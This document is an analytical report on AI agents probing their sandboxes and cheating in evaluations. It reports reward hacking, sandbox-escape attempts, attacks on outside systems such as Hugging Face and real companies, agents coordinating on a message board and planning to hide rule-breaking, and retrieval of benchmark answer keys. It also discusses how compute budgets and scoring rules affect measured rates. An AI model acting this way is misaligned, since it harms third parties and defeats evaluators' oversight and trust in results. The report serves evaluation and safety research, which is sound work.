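| AISI, capture-the-flag tasks | Attempts at out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts | Runs, probably 475 per model | Internet in at least some tasks | LLM monitor tested on known cases | 7.8–14.1% |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Out-of-scope actions on the live internet | 122 runs | Open internet, misuse filters off | Security alert, then automated and expert review | 10 runs |
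| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Passes by unintended solutions | 498 tasks, one run each per model | Internet, for installing software | Language model, with human checks of successes | 0–1% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Official answers found online | 1,634 transcripts | Web, where the task needed it | Docent, with human checks of a sample | 8 cases |
| Anthropic's review, as reported by InfoQ | Incidents involving real organisations' systems | 141,006 runs | Internet through misconfigured networks | Review of past transcripts | 6 runs |
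| Anthropic's weakened sandbox, as reported by Pogorelec | Use of outside credentials or files | Scenarios | Deliberate openings in the sandbox | Anthropic's own assessment | 3.1–39% |

Claude Mythos Preview's rate of 7.8% in AISI's study and Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% in Anthropic's don't show that the newer model cheats less often, because the studies counted different behavior. AISI counted any detected attempt at a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted the use of credentials or files that lay outside a sandbox with known weaknesses. Only a test of both models on AISI's tasks would show which has the higher rate on them.

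AISI and CAISI also define cheating differently, so the same transcript could count in one study and not in the other.

A model's rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. AISI's monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol in about one run in eight, while AISI notes that cheating "significantly affected" METR's evaluation of the same model. The safest comparisons are between models within a single study, with the same tasks, access and detector.

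### From runs to compute

A per-run rate is also a poor measure of how much compute agents used for probing. In AISI's study, a run counts once whether the agent issued one forbidden command and returned to the task or used its whole budget probing the sandbox.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let q be the share of runs that contain probing, r the average length of those runs relative to the others, measured in tokens, and s the share of tokens that goes into probing within them. Probing's share of all compute is then

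qrs / (qr + 1 − q)

For GPT-5.4, q is 14.1% if, for simplicity, we treat every detected attempt as probing. If the flagged runs are as long as the others and 1% of their tokens go into probing, then probing takes up 0.14% of all compute. If the flagged runs are five times as long and 80% of their tokens go into probing, it takes up 36%. These values of r and s are invented, but the published rate is compatible with both results.

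To measure the share directly, an evaluator would have to label individual steps in the transcripts and add up their tokens. AISI's monitor already labels individual actions, but AISI has published rates per run, not token totals. Kapoor and colleagues have released all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so other researchers could do this for the nine models on their leaderboard.

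## Why do models turn from the task to the system around it?

Rates of probing differ too much between models and between tests for a single cause to explain them. The evidence suggests four possible causes: the task can't be solved, training rewarded probing, the model misreads what is allowed or what is real, or the model is more able or more persistent than others. Unsolvable tasks preceded many of the best-documented cases. But responses to such tasks vary widely between models, and the few controlled experiments suggest that training and instructions account for much of this variation.

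### Tasks that nobody has solved

After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI reviewed its ExploitGym results and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its internal tests, despite many attempts. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one of the others.

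The association is strong, but OpenAI reconstructed it afterwards from runs it hadn't designed to answer this question. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one that can't keeps running and has more time to come across the board. Unsolved tasks would therefore have been somewhat overrepresented on the board even if being stuck did not itself push agents to probe.

Some of the 198 tasks unsolved so far may also be very hard rather than impossible, and a later model may solve them. Some of the other 700 may be impossible even though OpenAI has a correct answer on record. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so if its count of solved tasks came from the same scorer, the count may include flags that agents captured through a different flaw. The estimate from the benchmark's creators, which METR also cites, would put the number of impossible tasks at about 270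 to 360.

The agent that started the message board had a specific reason to think its task was impossible. The program it was attacking discarded the output of the flawed code, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. But the agent seems to have started probing before it was sure of this. While looking for hidden code on the package server, it discovered that it could write to the server, and it did not ask other agents for help until seven hours later.

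OpenAI found similar cases in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent looked for a solution at length, and tried and failed to get online through the package server. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file.

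The agent that tried to get into AISI's infrastructure from an outside service was also working on a task that a faulty configuration had made impossible to solve. It wrote its own code for the attempt, which set off a security alert. The agent did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI picked this out as an extreme case, so it isn't evidence of how often agents go this far.

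Broken tasks also played a part in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during cyber tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target machine. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model eventually broke into an outsider's system. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 had a working target, but after about 1,800 actions it had not found the flag, and it turned to a real company with a nearly identical name.

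A model can also leave the task without being stuck. Claude Mythos 5 used login details it had found in the exercise to reach the internet by its 30th action, which is too early for it to have run out of legitimate approaches.

### ImpossibleBench: impossible tasks on purpose

None of these cases shows how the same agent would have behaved on a working task or under different instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a controlled test that uses tasks deliberately made impossible. NIST cites this study for its finding that more capable models generally cheat more.

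Zhong and colleagues took short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and software bugs from SWE-bench. Each task has a written description and a set of tests that the finished program must pass. The researchers had a language model alter the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, the expected answer in one test is wrong, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, an added test contradicts an existing one, so no program can pass both without cheating.

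The researchers told agents to prioritize the description and not to change the tests, so any pass is a successful cheat. For SWE-bench, they also checked that the altered tests rejected both the correct fix and an empty one, and removed tasks where either passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. But GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, so an impossible task doesn't always lead to cheating.

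Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions while keeping the tasks the same.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
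| An option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions, with feedback | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and point out any faulty test instead of writing code to pass it. In these experiments, the same model could cheat almost always or almost never on the same impossible tasks. Much of the cheating seems to happen because the agent is given no acceptable way to give up. However, the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

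Anthropic later saw a similar effect with its internal research model. It used resampling, which means restarting a model from some point in a saved transcript, usually after changing something, and observing what it does next. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model quit within four turns every time when restarted from the moment it found its target gone. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when restarted from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real.

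ImpossibleBench provides limited evidence about probing. It can't show how much more models cheat when a task is impossible, because a model that passes the original task may or may not have cheated. The agents also had access to the tests, so they could cheat without examining any other system. The study therefore measures willingness to abandon the assigned task more directly than environment probing.

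Its models date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Anthropic tested newer models in two kinds of simulated scenario that had no legitimate solution. The first kind used capture-the-flag tasks that a model could solve only by going out of scope, and Anthropic counted the runs with a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The second kind used programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox.

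| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag runs | Attempted sandbox escape in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates are probably too high, because another AI ran the scenarios and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic is also wary of reading too much into the models' exact order. But every model faced tasks with no legitimate solution, and the rate of attempts to leave the sandbox still ranged from 0% to 70%, so something about the models must explain most of that range.

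### What training rewarded

Training is the obvious candidate, and one of OpenAI's training tasks shows how it could teach a model to probe. An agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that the post displayed a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. When the agent found that the intended tool didn't work for this, it explored its environment broadly and discovered that it had more control over the machine than OpenAI had intended. It used that control to change the time and earned a reward.

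The reward reinforced the broad exploration as well as the final change. The next time a tool fails, the model explores a little more readily. More exploration uncovers more openings, and each opening that leads to a reward strengthens the habit further. This process depends on faulty training tasks that contain an opening, because exploration that finds nothing isn't rewarded. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but can't catch every fault in training runs of this size.

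After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought (the reasoning models write as they work) from past training and test runs. It found that out-of-scope probing had increased during part of one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Probing was especially common when tools or internet access the agent expected were missing or faulty. Other cheating also increased over the training runs, and mostly involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

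The research model may even have learned about the package server, because it was being trained while agents were already using the server to leave notes and reach the internet. OpenAI's review also found that agents shared data with one another without permission far more often by the end of one run, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same.

This explanation is inferred after the fact. OpenAI found that probing and rewards for probing occurred in the same training, but it has not reported repeating the training without those rewards to see whether the increase in probing disappears. A model also becomes more skilled during training and might notice more openings for that reason alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* cautiously reports that training "may have inadvertently reinforced" some of the behaviour. METR's investigation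 can't settle the question because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Anthropic has better evidence that training can cause this kind of behaviour. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put the variant in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident with a task it could not complete honestly. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the released Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. The variant and the released Opus 4.8 had the same task, so the added training probably caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show that OpenAI's model went wrong for the same reason, since Anthropic set out to produce a model that would cheat.

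Training can also discourage this behavior. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more training on appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic then measured biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way past a rule or inconvenient evidence, on a scale from 1 to 10. The version with the extra training averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now believes this was a mistake.

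Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end. If rewards had been reinforcing such reasoning, it should have become more common. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible.

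### What the models believed about their situation

An agent might also exceed its limits because it misunderstands them. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt described a fictional exercise and told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation and appeared to believe it was one. In September, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that it was real.

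The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a real public repository. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. It could tell that they were real but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

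Mythos 5 behaved much the same even when it recognised that its target might be real. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them, as it had without the added signs. When told unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet, it did not publish the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

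Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the company (67% of replays, compared with 69% before). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. For Opus 4.7, a mistaken belief about permission does seem to have been part of the cause.

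These replays are experiments, but most start after the model has reached the internet, so they are better evidence of why a model stays off the task than of why it left.

OpenAI's agents mostly did not misunderstand the rules. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this and saw no agent conclude that cheating or hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it."

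When AISI asked models about their own cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks this might sometimes reflect a misunderstanding, and the instructions in its cyber-range test were unclear. But a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the action. What a model says can also depend on whether it is told its answers are private. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told this, and in 13% otherwise.

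### Ability and persistence

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models probe more. AISI's five models showed no clear increase in probing from one generation to the next, but *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found a strong relationship between ability and probing. In that study, 13 coding agents tried to improve machine-learning programs on 34 tasks, while a simulated user reported a score after each round and asked for a better one. The agents' files included the correct answers used to calculate that score. A second set of answers, hidden from the agents, showed whether the programs had really improved.

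Agents exploited the visible answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their results on the hidden answers and by how often they cheated. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The two findings can both be right. Chen and colleagues included some much weaker models, such as Meta's Llama 3 series, which rarely or never cheated. AISI tested five strong recent models, and a trend across a wide range of ability can disappear among models near the top. Part of the correlation may also reflect how each company trains its models, since OpenAI's models cheated in 61% of runs in Chen and colleagues' study and Anthropic's in 27%. The models in that study also didn't have to search the surrounding system to cheat, because the answers were already in the workspace.

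Both studies are correlational, because researchers can't make a model more capable and leave everything else about it unchanged. The trend also has clear exceptions. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, never tried to leave the sandbox. Greater capability probably helps an agent find and use a loophole, but it doesn't determine whether the agent looks for one.

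Persistence may matter more. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. This too is a reconstruction, and the effect of persistence is hard to separate from the effects of difficult tasks and long runs. Chen and colleagues directly tested pressure to continue. When the simulated user pushed harder for a better score, the agents that cheated did so for the first time in round 4 on average, instead of round 20. But agents could usually resist the pressure when explicitly told not to exploit the answers, which reduced the share of runs with cheating from 100% to 8.3%.

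Anthropic found that a model's own recent actions can have a similar effect. It restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when there was one turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents, and suspects that momentum from earlier actions also contributed to Mythos 5 explaining away evidence that the internet was real.

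## Does a larger compute budget lead to more probing?

An agent can work only until its token budget runs out, and evaluators have been raising budgets to find out what recent models can do. A larger budget also gives a stuck agent more time to examine the systems around it. Longer runs seem more likely to contain probing, but it is much less clear whether a larger budget makes an agent more inclined to probe, because the tasks that produce long runs are often the ones that lead agents to probe.

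### Why evaluators raise budgets

Evaluators limit the tokens, steps, time or money an agent may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until recently, a higher limit rarely changed the result, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and the company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 steps per attempt on their private cyber tasks. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

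In AISI's tests, every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore gained about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens. Single runs were still affordable under the 50-million limit, costing around $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. The suite has 70 to 80 tasks, so 8% is about six. The budget had a larger effect on the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in the horizon across models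 released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When an agent fails such a task under a small budget, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill or needed more tokens.

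Extra tokens help more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, scores barely changed between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort often lowered accuracy. But on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the success rates of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. The strongest case for raising the token limit is therefore in security testing, where agents also have the most reason to attack computers.

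### What a compute curve counts

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should report a curve instead of a single score, showing how performance grows with the number of tokens. They build the curve from individual runs. For run i, let sᵢ be its final score, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 if any of its submissions was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run's own curve is

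Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve for a set of N runs is the average

S(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t)

A successful run scores zero up to the token count where it first succeeds and keeps its score after that. The height of the average curve at 10 million tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then.

The token count t includes the input, output and reasoning tokens of the agent's model. McFadyen and colleagues leave out only the tokens used by separate judge models. In the formula, a token the agent used to scan the sandbox counts the same as one it used to work on the task.

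Suppose an agent uses 6 million tokens probing the sandbox, finds nothing, then returns to the task and solves it with another 4 million. This run counts as a success at 10 million tokens but as a failure under a 5-million cap, although the solution itself took only 4 million. In a second run, the same model goes straight to the task and solves it with 4 million tokens. The average success rate across the two runs is 0 up to 4 million tokens, 0.5 from there to 10 million, and 1 after that. The first run used its extra 6 million tokens on probing, so the second step in the curve only appears to be a gain from extra compute.

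The curve also can't go down, because a run that has produced a correct answer counts as a success even if the agent later replaces the answer with a wrong one. The main curve therefore doesn't show any harm that an agent does to its own work late in a run. For runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last submission instead.

The left side of the curve comes from runs with the largest budget, which is a more serious problem for questions about probing. An evaluator runs agents with, say, 50 million tokens and counts how many had succeeded by 5 million. This count matches the result of a true 5-million cap only if agents behave the same way under both budgets. An agent may explore early on if it knows it has plenty of tokens left, but go straight for the flag if it knows it has few. A curve built this way would miss that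 difference. The ExploitGym agents knew about their budgets and discussed them with one another.

### Reasoning effort and the ExploitGym message board

The most direct evidence on how working time affects probing comes from OpenAI's review of the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI had given agents a range of reasoning allowances, some far beyond what its products offer, to measure the most its models could do. It found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually take part in the message board. Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before and between its actions.

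Participation in the board is only a partial measure of probing. Most participants had probed at least a little, because an agent normally had to look around the package server to find the board, but an agent could also probe for days without finding it. The board's popularity also changed over time. According to METR, the first agents started on the evening of 7 July, the main board opened about a day later, and many agents ran for several days. An agent that stopped after a few hours on the first night had no board to find, while one still running on 11 July could come across hundreds of others at work. Some of the rise in participation with effort may therefore reflect how long agents had to find the board.

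Length alone can make probing more common per run even if an agent's tendencies never change. Suppose that an agent has a 2% chance of starting to probe in every million tokens, however long it has already worked. The chance that a run of T million tokens contains some probing is then

1 − 0.98ᵀ

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of probing in each million tokens, a rate invented for illustration. The chance that a run contains probing is then about 10% for 5 million tokens and about 64% for 50 million. Any constant rate gives the same kind of rise. So even if longer runs contain probing more often, the agent may be no more inclined to probe in its fiftieth million tokens than in its first.

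OpenAI's account suggests that the tendency to probe grows during a run, since its agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. The obvious reason is that they ran out of legitimate ideas. They may also have lost track of their limits. In a separate post about safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Very long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to replace earlier steps with summaries, which may leave out something the agent had learned about what was in scope.

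However, forgetting is a poor explanation for what happened in ExploitGym, where agents remembered the rule about the intended vulnerability and planned how to hide that they had broken it.

Contact with other agents may have mattered more than the compute budget. Reece (2026), commenting on OpenAI's technical report, suggests that working together seemed to convince agents that they could solve tasks that were impossible alone. If so, long runs increased probing partly by giving agents access to other agents, and an agent with the same budget in a properly isolated sandbox might have probed much less.

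### Hard tasks also make runs long

Unsolved tasks tend to produce the longest runs, and they also dominated discussion on the message board. Comparing long and short runs would therefore show more probing in the long ones even if budget size had no effect on behaviour. Some of the association also exists because probing uses tokens, which makes runs longer.

OpenAI's comparison by reasoning effort is better than a comparison by length, because the evaluator chooses the effort setting before the run starts. If OpenAI ran the same tasks and models at every setting, differences in task difficulty can't explain the rise in participation. But it doesn't break participation down by both effort and task, so readers can't check whether the tasks were the same. If OpenAI's internal research model ran at high effort more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, the comparison by effort is also partly a comparison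 of two models.

Reasoning effort also differs from a token budget. At a higher setting, a model reasons more around each action, so under a fixed budget it might take fewer actions and have fewer opportunities to probe. The ExploitGym result combines the effects of reasoning more and working longer. Evaluators deciding whether to raise a cap from 5 to 50 million tokens need to know the effect of working longer on its own.

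METR's investigation contains one comparison between agents with the same task but different budgets. The agent that started the message board had a much smaller budget, perhaps an ordinary one for the test, than an agent that arrived about ten hours later. The first agent sent the second its notes, reasoning that the second had a large budget left and "can take over research". The second agent went on to hand out hundreds of assignments.

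Both agents probed, so the smaller budget was enough for probing to occur. The larger budget seems to have affected how far the probing went and how many other agents became involved. However, two agents are very little evidence, and the second started with the first one's findings, so it never had to decide independently whether to give up on the task.

A higher cap can also increase the share of compute that goes into probing without changing any agent's behaviour. Suppose agents solve 78 of 100 tasks after 3 million tokens each, and never solve the other 22 but keep running until they reach the cap. The 22% matches the share of unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, but the token counts are invented.

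| Cap per run | Tokens on solved tasks | Tokens on unsolved tasks | Unsolved tasks' share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 234 million | 110 million | 32% |
| 50 million | 234 million | 1,100 million | 82% |

The extra budget goes entirely to tasks that no agent solves. If probing takes up half of the tokens agents use on those tasks, and none of the tokens they use on the others, it accounts for 16% of all compute under the small cap and 41% under the large one. In practice, a larger budget would also turn some of the 22 failures into successes, except where the tasks are impossible, and this would reduce the effect.

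The effect also depends on whether agents use the whole budget, and often they don't. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to stop a run when three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. In runs without feedback, this ended at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro before the budget ran out. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks through a command line, about 34% of such runs used the whole budget. The stopping rule depends only on submissions, so it would not stop an agent that probes for millions of tokens without submitting anything.

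A controlled test could show whether agents probe more because they expect a large budget or because they run for longer. An evaluator would run one model on one set of tasks, randomly assign each run a cap of 5 or 50 million tokens, tell the agent its cap, and compare the first 5 million tokens of each run. More probing in that stretch under the larger cap would mean that expecting a large budget changes the agent's behavior. If the two groups behave the same up to that point and probing appears only later, the extra time is responsible. Including tasks known to be solvable would show whether either effect also occurs when the task is possible.

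### A search of 30 million tokens

A case outside security shows that an agent can switch from solving a task to probing late in a run. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent setup on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model began one question by searching normally, covering dozens of sites in twelve languages and processing around 30 million tokens.

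After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from a test. It considered whether the question had no answer, went through a list of known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp and obtained the protected answers. It did the same on one other question. It confirmed the first answer with a normal web search before submitting it, but submitted the second directly.

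Opus 4.6 tried this approach on 16 more questions and failed, mostly because it could not open or reach the files it needed. In four cases, probing completely displaced the task. The model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer.

If the model had behaved the same way under a cap of 10 million tokens, the 30-million-token run would have ended as an ordinary failure. The transcript would have shown an agent searching the web as instructed, with no sign that it would look for the answer key if it had more tokens. Small test budgets can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate a model's tendency to cheat, just as AISI found that they lead evaluators to underestimate its skill.

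There is no reason to treat 30 million tokens as a typical turning point. The Decoder gives the figure for one run, and other agents, such as Claude Mythos 5, have left their tasks much sooner. The BrowseComp run is another example of the link between length and difficulty, since the search was so long because the model could not find the answer.

The Decoder also reports that such cases occurred at a rate of 0.87% with several agents working together and 0.24% with a single agent. It is unclear what these rates count, since 0.87% of 1,266 questions is 11, which doesn't match the 18 attempts to find the answer key. Several agents probably use more tokens than one, so the difference fits the idea that more compute leads to more shortcuts. But they can also search in parallel and share findings, and either could produce the difference even with the same budget.

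Anthropic had not restricted how the model searched, and it does not class the behaviour as an alignment failure. This makes little difference to the measurement, because BrowseComp is meant to test whether a model can find obscure facts, and CAISI's definition counts obtaining the answer key as cheating even if no rule forbids it.

### Dividing tokens between the task and the probing

Much of the uncertainty would disappear if evaluators published how many tokens agents used on the task and how many on probing the systems around it. No such breakdown seems to be available, but studies of token use, including those of coding agents, show that evaluators can already measure a lot.

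McFadyen and colleagues count a model's output tokens separately from its total and measure how many it needs for each task it solves. Newer models needed fewer output tokens per solved task on both of their software engineering benchmarks. They also record how many answers a model submitted and whether a run ended because the model succeeded, repeated itself or ran out of budget. These measures can show that an agent used 10 million tokens without a result, but not what it was doing. METR's categories describe what agents discussed, but not how many tokens the work took.

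Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, comes closer to showing waste. With a very small budget, the figure is high because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong failing runs. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in difficult cyber tasks. They attribute the later rise to agents that have made a fatal error, followed an unproductive approach or met a problem they can't solve. Probing would add to the rise, but so would an honest attempt that kept trying a bad idea, so the two can't be distinguished from the cost figure alone.

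Some steps in a transcript would be hard to classify as either task work or probing. An agent that lists installed packages may be trying to repair something, looking for useful tools or starting an attempt to leave the sandbox. Even with perfect labels, the result would depend on how the evaluator counts tokens. If the count includes the earlier messages that the model rereads at every step, the output of a probing command is counted again at each later step, even long after the agent has returned to the task.

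In a hypothetical run of 50 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and the model processes the full record every time. The agent probes for the first 20 steps and works on the task for the remaining 30. The probing steps use 420,000 of the run's 2.55 million tokens, or 16%. But during the next 30 steps, the model also processes another 1.2 million tokens by rereading the 40,000 that the probing added to the record. If the evaluator counts these as probing too, probing makes up 64% of the tokens, compared with 40% of the steps.

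The three figures measure different things. The 16% is what the agent used while it was probing, and the 64% also includes what the probing added to the rest of the run. The larger figure is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know how much of a token budget was left for the task, because rereading also counts against the cap. Anyone publishing a share of compute would need to state the rule used to calculate it, or two evaluators could report very different amounts of probing from the same transcript.

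## How does probing distort a capability score?

Probing can make a capability score too high when the agent finds a shortcut and the scorer accepts it as a solution. It can make the score too low when the agent uses tokens it needed for the task on the surrounding system. The score can also leave out an ability entirely if the agent shows it somewhere the scorer doesn't examine. All three can happen in one set of runs. When evaluators find cheating in the transcripts, they have to decide how to score the affected runs. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

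### One hundred runs, three scores

Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times. It solves the task properly in 40 runs, passes by cheating in 10 and fails in 50. An evaluator who detects all 10 cheating runs can treat them in three ways.

| Treatment of the ten cheated runs | Calculation | Score | How many of the ten the model could have solved properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40/100 | 40% | None |
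| Count them as successes | 50/100 | 50% | All |
| Drop them | 40/90 | 44.4% | The same share as in the other runs, or about 4.4 |

The last column is the assumption behind each rule. The evaluator wants to know how often the model can solve these tasks properly. If p is the share of the ten cheated runs that the model would have solved without cheating, the answer is

(40 + 10p) / 100

The three rules set p to 0, 1 and 0.444. The transcripts rarely show which value is right, because the agent took the shortcut instead of finishing an honest attempt.

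Dropping the cheated runs avoids distorting the score only if their tasks are as easy as the rest. Suppose half of the 100 runs are on easy tasks, where the agent solves 38, fails 12 and never cheats. On the hard tasks, it solves 2, fails 38 and cheats in 10. Its success rate in the hard runs without cheating is 2 in 40, or 5%. At that rate, it would have solved about 0.5 of the 10 cheated runs legitimately, so the best estimate of its overall success rate is 40.5%. Dropping the cheated runs gives 44.4% (40 of 90) because it removes only hard runs.

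The correct figure may lie outside the range of 40% to 50%. Suppose that in 20 of the 50 failed runs the agent used most of its token budget on probing and found nothing, and that it would have solved six of them if it had kept to the task. The correct figure is then between 46% and 56%, depending on p. None of the three rules corrects for this, because they change only the scores of runs that passed.

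Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a coding model is worse off if the score is too high. For an evaluator checking that a model is below a danger threshold, a score that is too low is the more serious error, and counting cheated runs as failures lowers the score.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

In the invented example, the choice of rule changes the score by at most ten percentage points. It can have a much larger effect on METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. The hours indicate the task's difficulty, not the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

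METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model then attempts each task in six independent runs.

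Next, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the probability of success on a task:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

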